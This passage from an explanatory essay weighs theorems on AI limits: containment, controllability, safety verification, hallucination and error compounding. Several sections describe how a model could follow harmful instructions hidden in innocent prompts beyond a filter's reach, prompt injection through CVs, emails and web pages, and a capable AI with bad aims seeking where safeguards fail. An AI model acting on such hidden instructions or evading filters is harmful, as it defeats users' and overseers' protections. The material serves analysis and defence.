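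The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that restricting the programs would defeat the purpose, because a machine that could help with epidemics or climate change would need to be fully general. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) answered that even a machine better than people at everything they do would not need to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also follow any program, and nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle. CSER accepted that advanced AI might still be very hard to predict in practice.

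The result also depends heavily on how containment is defined. The control program has to allow everything harmless, so it needs a perfect detector. A more cautious program could stop the machine whenever it was unsure whether an action was harmless. It would block some useful actions, perhaps most, but no theorem prevents it from blocking all the harmful ones.

A time limit can also make the question decidable. Somebody could find out whether a program will do harm within the next hour by running a copy for an hour in an accurate simulation of the world. *Free Agency and Determinism* discusses a similar result by the physicist Seth Lloyd, who showed that the decisions of time-limited machines are computable, although any general method of predicting them must sometimes take longer than the machines do. The simulation would be the harder part because, as Parnas argued about missile defence,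 nobody knows everything that the machine will meet.

Alfonseca and colleagues conceded that approximate methods could work, with at best "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Their theorem would therefore allow a checker that was wrong once in a trillion decisions. They also illustrated the difficulty of containment with the busy beaver problem, citing about 40 five-state machines that nobody had been able to show would halt or run forever. A 2024 proof resolved all of them. Their argument still supports the narrower claim that no program can perfectly sort all possible programs into harmful and harmless. The claim that nobody could contain a superintelligence is untested, because nobody has built one.

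### Is advanced AI uncontrollable?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a broader claim in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He writes that "the AI control problem is not solvable" and that people can hope only for safer AI. He complains that safety researchers assume a solution exists, although computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in it. But engineers in most fields do not wait for such a proof, and nobody proved in advance that people could make air travel safe.

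He focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and accepts that people can fully control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses. His formal proof concerns what he calls explicit control, in which the machine obeys every order literally. A self-driving car under explicit control would stop at once when told to, even in the middle of a motorway. If somebody orders such a machine to disobey, it disobeys whether it follows the order or refuses it, so the control is imperfect.

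Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves point out that the proof establishes little. It applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even to a person's control over himself. Armies function even though no soldier could obey an order to disobey. The proof also leaves open whether people could control a machine that used common sense or worked out what they meant.

The argument therefore depends mostly on a premise that is not mathematical. Yampolskiy holds that for risks to humanity's existence "there is no such thing as partial safety". This is more reasonable than it sounds, because extinction is irreversible. A 1% chance of extinction each year becomes a 63% chance over a century. But if better methods cut the yearly chance to 0.01%, the chance over a century would be about 1%, which most people would consider an enormous improvement. None of the theorems sets a minimum for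 the yearly chance.

### The "Alignment Trap"

Theorems about how much computation a task requires could matter more in practice, since real checkers have limited time. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) combines several such results and calls the safety of machine learning "logically impossible". The argument assumes that the AI is flexible enough to reproduce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large set of inputs, and that it counts as safe only if it is harmless on every possible input. It also assumes that more errors never mean less risk, and that society's tolerance for error shrinks towards zero as AI becomes more capable.

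One result is that checking for perfect safety is "coNP-complete". A single harmful input proves a system unsafe, but every known method of proving that no such input exists takes time that grows explosively with the input's length, at least for the hardest systems.

Yao extends this result to systems that may make a few errors, but only if the tolerated error rate is below the system's smallest possible nonzero error rate. For a system with 100-bit inputs, that is one error in about 10³⁰ inputs. Yao expects society to demand a rate of one in a billion, and argues that checking complex systems to this standard is intractable. But the threshold falls as inputs get longer, and it drops below one in a billion at 30 bits, or about four letters of text, so the theorem does not cover systems with longer inputs at that tolerance. About 3 billion random tests without a failure would support a claim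 that a system meets the one-in-a-billion standard, if the tests resembled real use.

Yao's best point is that random tests are not enough against an opponent. A capable AI with bad aims might search for situations in which its safeguards fail, and so might a human attacker, so it is sensible to require safety in the worst situation. But the theorem is about the system that is hardest to check, and engineers can choose to build one that is easier to check.

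A second result is meant to show that training will never find a safe network. Yao argues that a tiny change to any safe network's settings can make it unsafe, so the safe networks contain no solid region and must have zero volume among all possible networks. The last step is invalid. The irrational numbers between 0 and 1 contain no solid stretch either, because there are fractions everywhere among them, yet a number picked at random from that range is almost certain to be irrational. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple systems (0.372%) had a hazard rate below 1%, and training does not choose at random.

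The paper's central paradox is that people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules, but teaching a machine to be safe requires examples that only a complete list could supply. The argument resembles Bar-Hillel's mistake about translation, because networks can learn what nobody has written down from a limited number of examples. They learn it imperfectly, so the paradox may count against guarantees of perfection, but it does not show that safety is impossible. Yao also writes that the barriers are "not a declaration of impossibility" and suggests looking for systems that are safe by construction.

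### Building from parts already proved safe

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) develop that suggestion in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI, but argue that this is unnecessary because engineers can start with a few components that have a desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Engineers can build any number of systems this way, and every one will have the property.

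Their clearest example is halting. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple steps, each of which finishes, so the network always halts. If its inputs also have a fixed length, somebody could in theory check every one, so whether it ever produces a harmful output is decidable. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments could receive 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of 100 pieces each, so nobody will ever check them all.

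Agents are harder to check because they run a model repeatedly and may never stop. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces an agent into a final state after a set number of steps. Such a counter is easy to add, and many developers already limit how long an agent can run.

If every part of a network is guaranteed to halt, so is the whole network. Harmlessness can't be proved this way, because a single multiplication is neither harmful nor harmless, and proving that each one is correct doesn't show whether the network will help someone commit fraud. Melo and colleagues therefore add a judge, a program that checks every output and replaces a bad one with a safe default. The combined system is then guaranteed to meet the judge's criteria. They assume that a correct judge is already available, and they acknowledge that defining it is the main difficulty.

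This works well for simple properties. If a neural network controls a lift, an ordinary program can block any command to move with the doors open, regardless of how the network works. Engineers can also prove some facts about small networks directly. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University did so for experimental networks that advise pilots how to avoid collisions, each with 300 artificial neurons. But nobody has written an exact definition of a harmless answer to an arbitrary question, so the judge would probably have to be another trained network, which would also need checking. Melo and colleagues leave language models to future work. Their reply refutes the argument from undecidability, but nobody can yet use it to prove that a large language model is harmless.

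### Guards that are weaker than the model

Many AI companies already use imperfect judges, such as filters that block dangerous requests and answers. A filter usually has to use much less computing power than the model it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that this difference in computing power can be a serious weakness.

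The main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In a standard version, the solver squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a certain large number, and repeats this perhaps a billion times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers do not help. The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough, and that the filter runs much faster than the model. Under these assumptions, there is a model that could find and follow a harmful instruction hidden in an innocent-looking prompt, while the filter would run out of time before it could detect anything hidden.

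A similar theorem applies to filters that check answers, and it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. For any model, there is another model and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's ordinary ones.

Both results show that a bad combination exists, without showing that it is common. Ball and colleagues grant that their model may behave in a contrived way, but note that attacks that looked artificial in theory have later worked in practice. In 2016 a thief used a supposedly far-fetched flaw to take more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network. Ball and colleagues conclude that no filter outside a model can make it safe, which is right if they mean that no such filter works for every possible model. The theorem doesn't estimate how often a filter will fail on an ordinary model that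 wasn't built to solve hidden puzzles. It is more worrying for a model that might be trying to get past the filter, as a computer virus tries to get past a scanner.

The theorem covers only filters that have no access to the model's internals, and developers can build other kinds. In 2025 Anthropic tested filters that check only the text going in and out, and the success rate of automated attacks fell from 86% to 4.4%. In January 2026 it described a newer version that also uses signals from the model's internal calculations and refuses only about 0.05% of ordinary requests. Such filters are useful but, like virus scanners, they don't guarantee that every attack will be caught.

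### Altered images and the geometry of large spaces

An older argument about hostile input came from image recognition. Researchers had found that changes too small for people to notice could make a network mistake one object for another, and new defences kept failing. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, a 2018 paper by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, examined whether geometry makes such errors unavoidable.

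A picture with 10,000 pixels is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. On a sphere of radius 1 in that space, 95% of the surface lies within 0.02 of the equator. Any other border that divides the surface in half has at least as much of the surface within the same distance. If pictures were spread fairly evenly over the sphere, and a classifier put half of them on each side of some border, a tiny change would move almost any picture across it. Shafahi and colleagues proved results of this kind for any classifier, provided that the pictures in each class are not too concentrated in one part of the space.

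Real photographs are probably concentrated in a very small part of the space of possible images, since almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like static. The theorem would also apply to human sight, but people are not usually fooled by changes they cannot notice, which suggests that real pictures do not meet the theorem's condition. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged pictures of handwritten digits, which added dimensions, and found that the networks did not become easier to fool.

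Networks have since become harder to fool. On a standard test with small photographs, the best network in 2018 classified about 45% of deliberately altered pictures correctly. The best in 2024 classified about 74% of them correctly, compared with about 94% of unaltered pictures. These gains show that defences can improve, but they are consistent with the theorem, which did not establish how vulnerable networks must be to altered photographs.

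### Instructions hidden in a document

The most pressing problem of this kind for language models is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into material the model will read. For example, a job applicant might hide a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that there may never be a complete defence.

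He compares the problem with SQL injection, an attack in which somebody types a command into a website's form and the site's database runs it. That attack has an exact remedy, because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to give less weight to instructions in a document, but nothing inside the model enforces the distinction between commands and data.

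David C is making an engineering judgement, and he writes only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fully solve the problem. His claim depends on how present models work, so a new design that really separated instructions from data could overturn it. The theorems don't depend on that, but his claim is much more useful to someone deciding this year whether an AI system should read strangers' emails.

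A defence that usually works is less useful against attackers than against accidents, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through and then use the same trick on everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, argues that stopping 99% of attacks is not good enough. Willison (2025) points out that the remedy for SQL injection works every time when programmers apply it correctly, and that databases would not be safe if it worked only 99% of the time. Virus scanners are still useful with a similar failure rate, partly because computers have other protections.

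Defences had improved by the start of 2026 but were still incomplete. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported getting past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, by adapting their attacks to each one. A month later Anthropic said that about 1% of attacks on its browser assistant succeeded, and called this a meaningful risk. At that rate, if such assistants opened web pages containing an attacker's instructions 10,000 times, the attack would succeed about 100 times.

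David C therefore recommends limiting the damage with ordinary programs outside the model. One rule he likes is that a model reading something from an outsider should have no more power than the outsider has. An assistant that reads a stranger's email could then summarise it but not send files or make payments. In 2025, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich built a similar but more elaborate system. It plans its actions from the user's request alone, before it reads anything from outside, and a conventional program controls where information can go. It completed 77% of a standard set of office tasks with a proof that certain attacks could not succeed, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

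## Must language models make things up?

Language models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then one of the best openly available models, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. A false statement that a language model presents as fact is called a hallucination, and some are expensive. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) mention lawyers who had to pay $5,000 for submitting research that cited invented cases.

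In 2024 Scientific American ran the headline "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating", and a year later Nature said in a headline that hallucinations "can't be stopped". Several mathematical proofs seem to support these claims. One constructs, for any given model, a set of true answers that the model gets wrong. Another derives a minimum error rate from statistics, and the conclusion of a third is that the things people want from an answer conflict with each other.

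### A truth built to contradict the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a model as a program that gives one answer to each question. They define a model as hallucinating if it gets at least one question wrong at every stage of its training. Their proof resembles Turing's argument about the halting problem. They list the models and the questions, then choose the true answers so that every model on the list gets at least one wrong.

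| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Model B | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Model C | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Truth, first version | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Truth, second version | 5 | 8 | 10 |

In the first version of the truth, the correct answer to question 1 is Model A's answer plus 1, the correct answer to question 2 is Model B's answer plus 1, and the correct answer to question 3 is Model C's answer plus 1. Each model is therefore wrong at least once, and the same method works for an endless list of models. More training does not help, because the list includes every model at every stage of its training.

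The second version makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions. The true answer to question 2 is one more than the larger of A's and B's answers, and the true answer to question 3 is one more than the largest of the first three models' answers. Model A is then wrong about every question, Model B about every question from the second onwards, and so on down the list. Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the construction to models that give probabilities instead of single answers, and calls the truth built against them a "nemesis".

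The proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers in terms of what the models answer. Real facts, such as the chemical symbol for gold being Au, don't depend on what any model says. Applying the theorem to real models requires assuming that a good model must be right in every world a computer could describe, including one designed to contradict it, which no encyclopedia or human expert could do either.

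Ziwei Xu and colleagues also define hallucination very broadly. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects that their definition allows only one correct output for each question, so even "I don't know" counts as an error unless it is that output. Ziwei Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also exempt models that can consult outside sources, such as a search engine or a database, from their most general theorem, and most popular chatbots can now do this.

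The paper's more realistic examples are problems that take too long to solve. A list of every 100-letter string of a's and b's would have about 10³⁰ entries, so no model could print it. But a model could reply that the list is too long to print, or write a short program that would eventually produce it.

### Wrong infinitely often, but rarely

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) infers that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional" from the infinite number of errors models make. This does not follow. Suppose that half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question from 21 onwards is wrong about infinitely many questions, but only about one user in a million will ask one of them.

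*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as anyone likes, even though infinitely many questions still cause one. This requires enough training questions, drawn at random from the same source as users' questions and all paired with acceptable answers.

Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a program that memorises its training sample. Most questions are shorter than some length, and there are only finitely many questions that short, so a large enough sample will contain almost all the ones people ask. But that sample would be impractically large. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters, and the theorem assumes nothing about language that would let the program skip the gibberish. They offer the program only to prove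 that the diagonal argument sets no minimum failure rate, and it does prove this.

Xu and colleagues therefore prove only the narrower claim that no model can be right about every question in every conceivable world. If a real model invents a birthday, the cause must be its data or its training.

### Birthdays that appear only once

The statistical argument is more informative because it gives a minimum rate. It applies to base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to be assistants, and to arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses the example of *The Shining* coming out in 1977. A model can learn that date only by reading it, whereas it can add two numbers it has never seen together if it has learned how to add.

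Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern somebody whose birthday appears only once. If we removed any one of those 20 million, the rest of the text would not contain that person's birthday. This suggests that one more statement from the same source would have about a 20% chance of being about somebody new. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimation method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

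A base model learns to imitate its training text. The text gives a date for every person it mentions, so the model will also give dates for people whose birthdays it has never seen. It can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. If users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them, the model should therefore give a false birthday nearly 20% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues prove a precise version for questions with arbitrary answers. With a probability of at least 99%,

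error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training statements and δ measures miscalibration. In the example, s is 0.2, E is 364 and N is 100 million, so the error rate is at least 18% minus δ. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be about 0.9, so the lower bound would be negative and tell us nothing about the error rate.

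A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. For example, if a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. Base models tend to be well calibrated, because otherwise a simple adjustment to their probabilities would improve their predictions of their training text. If a developer then trains the model to say "I don't know" about everyone whose birthday it has not seen, it no longer imitates that text, which always gave a date. Its calibration error, δ, therefore rises to about 0.2, and the minimum error rate falls to zero.

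Kalai and colleagues themselves conclude that "hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". They describe a system that would never hallucinate, consisting of a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which answers "I don't know" to everything else. They also reproduce OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model and less so after further training. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) reduced hallucination in controlled experiments by deliberately making models miscalibrated, so that the models favoured facts they had learned well.

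The statistical argument holds for calibrated base models. But hardly anyone uses a base model as an assistant, so we can't infer from the argument how often the models people do use must hallucinate.

### Tests that reward guessing

If developers can train a model to abstain, meaning to decline to answer, why do so many models still guess? Kalai and colleagues blame the way people grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore scores 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

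Developers compete on tests that reward guessing, so they have a reason to produce models that bluff like a student in an exam. Adding a few tests for hallucination would not change this much if the main ones still rewarded guessing. Access to a search engine helps, but when a search finds nothing, guessing still scores better than abstaining.

This explanation fits the incentives well, but it's harder to show how much of the problem it accounts for. A model also has to recognise when it doesn't know something, and changing the scoring would not by itself teach it to do that.

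### Four demands on one answer

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, argues that even a model with all the relevant knowledge faces a conflict between four goals. He treats the parts of the model as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and competing to influence the answer. His goals are that the bidders report what they know truthfully, that the answer carries no more confidence than they supplied, that every bidder with relevant knowledge has a reason to take part, and that the answer is the best their knowledge allows. Using a theorem from auction economics, he proves that no method of combining the bids can meet all four goals if the bidders all share some relevant fact and compete to assert it.

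Karpowicz illustrates the conflict with a question about how talks between two countries ended. The model has information that one country wanted a trade agreement, but none about the outcome. It could invent a deal that cut tariffs by 15%, or it could refuse to answer. It could also answer that the countries were discussing trade and that it doesn't know what they decided. That last answer is true and uses all the information the model has. Karpowicz's only objection is that users may find it irritating and prefer the invented deal. This is a good reason to expect hallucinations from a model trained to please people, but it does not make them unavoidable.

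A related theorem shows what Karpowicz means by excess confidence. Suppose one part of a model gives the correct next word a 90% chance, another gives it 10%, and the model averages them to 50%. A standard penalty for poor predictions is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct word. The penalties for the two parts are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20, but the penalty for the combined prediction is 0.69. He counts the difference of 0.51 as confidence that the parts did not supply. But nothing in this example is false, and 50% seems a sensible compromise between two parts that disagree.

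Karpowicz acknowledges that excess confidence can accompany a correct answer, that its size depends on how one divides the model into parts, and that his results are not "a proof that every model or every query must fail". The paper's title overstates the result. The theorem holds under its conditions, but it does not predict how often a model will make false statements.

### New facts

Suzuki and colleagues' result assumes that future questions will resemble the training data. Bowen Xu replies that the world is open, meaning that new things keep happening and people keep finding new tasks for their machines. He recalls Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects to be fed every morning because it always has been, until the day the farmer kills it. No finite amount of experience rules out such a surprise. Xu's argument is close to the no free lunch argument, which he cites, but his premise is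 more plausible because he assumes only that some future cases will break the old patterns, not that the world has no patterns.

Bowen Xu distinguishes several kinds of error. A model that gives a former capital of China as the current one has outdated knowledge, which he does not call hallucination. A model that contradicts its own training data has memorised badly, and developers can correct that. But whenever a model extends a pattern to a new case, it may extend it wrongly. He adds that abstaining does not solve this, because a model should be able to answer some questions it has not seen. If it has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself, it should be able to work out twice 1. A second model checking the first would also face new cases, so it would make mistakes too.

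Bowen Xu is right that any system that goes beyond its records will sometimes be wrong, and this is true of people too. But a model can be wrong without presenting a guess as fact. It can say how sure it is, or look up last week's election result instead of guessing it. Xu notes that models could avoid many supposedly inevitable errors by answering "I don't know". Models can exercise this kind of caution even though new facts will always make it necessary.

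### How often leading models guess

In November 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses a point and declining to answer scores nothing. All but three of the models it first tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one.

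The current version of Artificial Analysis' test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. For example, a model that gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a hallucination rate of 10/40, or 25%, although only 10% of its responses were false. The rate measures what a model does when it can't answer correctly, not how often a chatbot misleads people in ordinary use, where many questions are easier. When the firm updated the test, it removed questions that had become too easy.

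In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1's rate was probably higher still, at about 69% based on its published scores.

Leading models' rates range from 4% to 59%, which suggests that the rate depends mostly on how developers train their models and what they reward. If mathematics forced models to guess, we would expect them to guess about equally often, because they learn from broadly similar text and all meet facts that appear only once. Google's results also suggest that training matters. In late 2025 its Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the original version of the test, and a year later Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% on the revised one. No leading model has reached zero, so the prediction that models will never stop hallucinating has held so far,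 but the stronger claim that the rate must remain high no longer holds, at least for questions of this kind.

However, a low rate does not show that a model knows much, because a program that declined every question would score 0%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

### What abstaining costs

A model that abstains when it is unsure also loses the guesses that would have been right. The published scores of three models can be used to estimate how each answered per 100 questions.

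| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |

Gemini 4 Carbon gave 9 fewer correct answers than Claude Fable 5.1 and 17 fewer wrong ones. When Carbon answered, it was wrong less than a tenth of the time, while Fable was wrong almost a quarter of the time. Gemini 4 Argon, which had the lowest rate of the leading models, can't have answered more than about 48 questions correctly, or its overall score would have been among the top three. Some of these gaps may reflect differences in what the models know rather than in how readily they abstain.

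A comparison within one model avoids that problem. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small experiment that gave older OpenAI models 50 questions, some without enough evidence to answer them. Just telling GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to abstain when they lacked enough evidence reduced their hallucinations to zero, but they also declined about 10% of the questions they could have answered.

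Based on the figures in the table, Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. A pharmacist checking a dose should therefore prefer Carbon, though somebody practising for a pub quiz might prefer Fable.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, a wrong answer would lose 9 points and a correct one would gain 1. A model that was 80% sure would then lose a point on average by answering, so it should abstain. If a wrong answer lost only 1 point, the same model would gain 0.6 points on average and should answer. A model trained on such tests could guess more readily for a quiz player than for a pharmacist, whose questions carry a greater risk of harm if answered wrongly.

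## Do small errors add up until long tasks must fail?

A model that doesn't know a birthday can decline to give it, but an agent in the middle of a long job usually has to carry on, and each step builds on earlier ones. Even a low error rate might therefore ruin any job that is long enough. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and then Meta's chief AI scientist, drew this conclusion about language models in 2023. He wrote in a set of lecture slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". An auto-regressive large language model (LLM) produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the ones it has already written.

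### The arithmetic

Suppose each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, and no later token can correct it. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls towards zero as n grows. The same formula applies to the steps of an agent's task.

| Success rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
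| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | Practically zero |
| 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

In posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepted that training could reduce the per-token error rate e, but wrote that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". In his slides, he called it "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and never corrected. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). By September 2025 he had added the words "assuming independence of errors" to the slide (LeCun, 2025, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*).

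Long tasks could still be bound to fail even if errors were not independent. If a run that has gone well so far always has at least a 1% chance of going wrong at the next step, its chance of finishing without an error still falls towards zero as the task gets longer. The argument depends most on the premise that errors are never corrected. Suppose that an agent has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, but that once it has gone wrong, it has a 20% chance at each step of noticing and repairing the damage. After a few dozen steps, the chance that it has no unrepaired error settles at about 95% (0.20/0.21), however long the task is.

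Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, also accepts the algebra but questions whether errors are independent and permanent when a program checks the model's work. LeCun seems to have allowed for this reply. According to an attendee's notes, bitdribble's *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023), he thought adding a planner or a chain of thought to a language model could solve the problem.

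### Multiplication and the Towers of Hanoi

Early experiments seemed to support LeCun. His slides cite *Faith and Fate* (2023), in which Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested language models on problems that require many small steps, such as multiplying long numbers. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only about 4% of the time. Dziri and colleagues also argued on theoretical grounds that errors in such problems compound exponentially.

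*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple, tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer. One test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed, from 31 for five disks to 1,023 for ten. The models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate soon fell to zero beyond that.

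Critics pointed out that listing every move for the largest puzzles might need more text than the models could produce, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles in another test had no solution. The models also had no tools, although a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi. These are good objections to the paper's claims about reasoning, but they don't explain all the failures. A puzzle with eight disks takes only 255 moves, which fits comfortably in an answer.

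In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out that the models began with the right plan and followed it for many moves. They infer that the models failed at carrying out the plan, not at reasoning. This supports part of LeCun's argument, since a model can have the right plan and still eventually make a mistake in following it.

### Mistakes that breed mistakes

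Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number, and then showed it one word at a time. The model had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total. Most models almost always got the first step right, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 words without an error.

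The error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers. The more wrong answers they put in, the more mistakes the model made at the hundredth step. A model trained to continue text seems to continue a record full of errors with more errors. Larger models had the same weakness. LeCun's formula treats the error rate as constant, so it overestimated how reliable these models would be.

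Reasoning models did not have this weakness. Versions of Qwen3 trained to think before answering were about as accurate after a record full of errors as after a correct one. In another test, models had to add up a long list of numbers in a single answer. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Large models that answered without reasoning first failed after a handful of steps. If GPT-5's errors were independent and never corrected, it made about one error every 10,000 steps.

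Sinha and colleagues also pointed out that compounding magnifies small improvements in accuracy. If a model succeeds on each step with probability p, it has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without a mistake. That is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%, so an improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on an ordinary test, lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

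### A million steps without an error

Voting can also correct errors at each step of a long task. Suppose a model gets each step wrong 1% of the time, and nine independent copies vote on every step. The majority is wrong only if at least five copies are wrong, which happens about once in 80 million steps. A task of a million steps would then succeed about 99% of the time. Without the vote, its chance of success would be less than one in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰.

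In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested a system on the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh agent that saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, because a model that rambles has often become confused. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length, and completed the puzzle without a mistake.

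If the model is wrong once in a thousand attempts at a step and always makes the same mistake, requiring a two-vote lead gives it about a 35% chance of completing the puzzle, while a three-vote lead raises this to 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step.

Errors in the experiment by Meyerson and colleagues were not completely independent, just as separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. One move took 18 rounds of voting. The first two votes were also both wrong more often than expected by chance, especially when the system tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. Majority voting helped only slightly in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, possibly because their voters all read the same record of earlier answers, including any mistakes, whereas Meyerson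 and colleagues gave each agent a clean start.

The experiment refutes the claim that a system built from error-prone language models cannot complete a very long task. But the task was unusually convenient, because the strategy came with the instructions, every move had one correct answer, and the whole position fitted into a short message. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested execution rather than insight, and that nobody knows which important tasks can be divided into such small steps. A lawyer who chooses the wrong line of argument usually can't discover the mistake by asking eight colleagues with the same training, because they may all make it too.

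### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress on more realistic tasks, mostly in software. It times skilled people on each task, then lets a model try it. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

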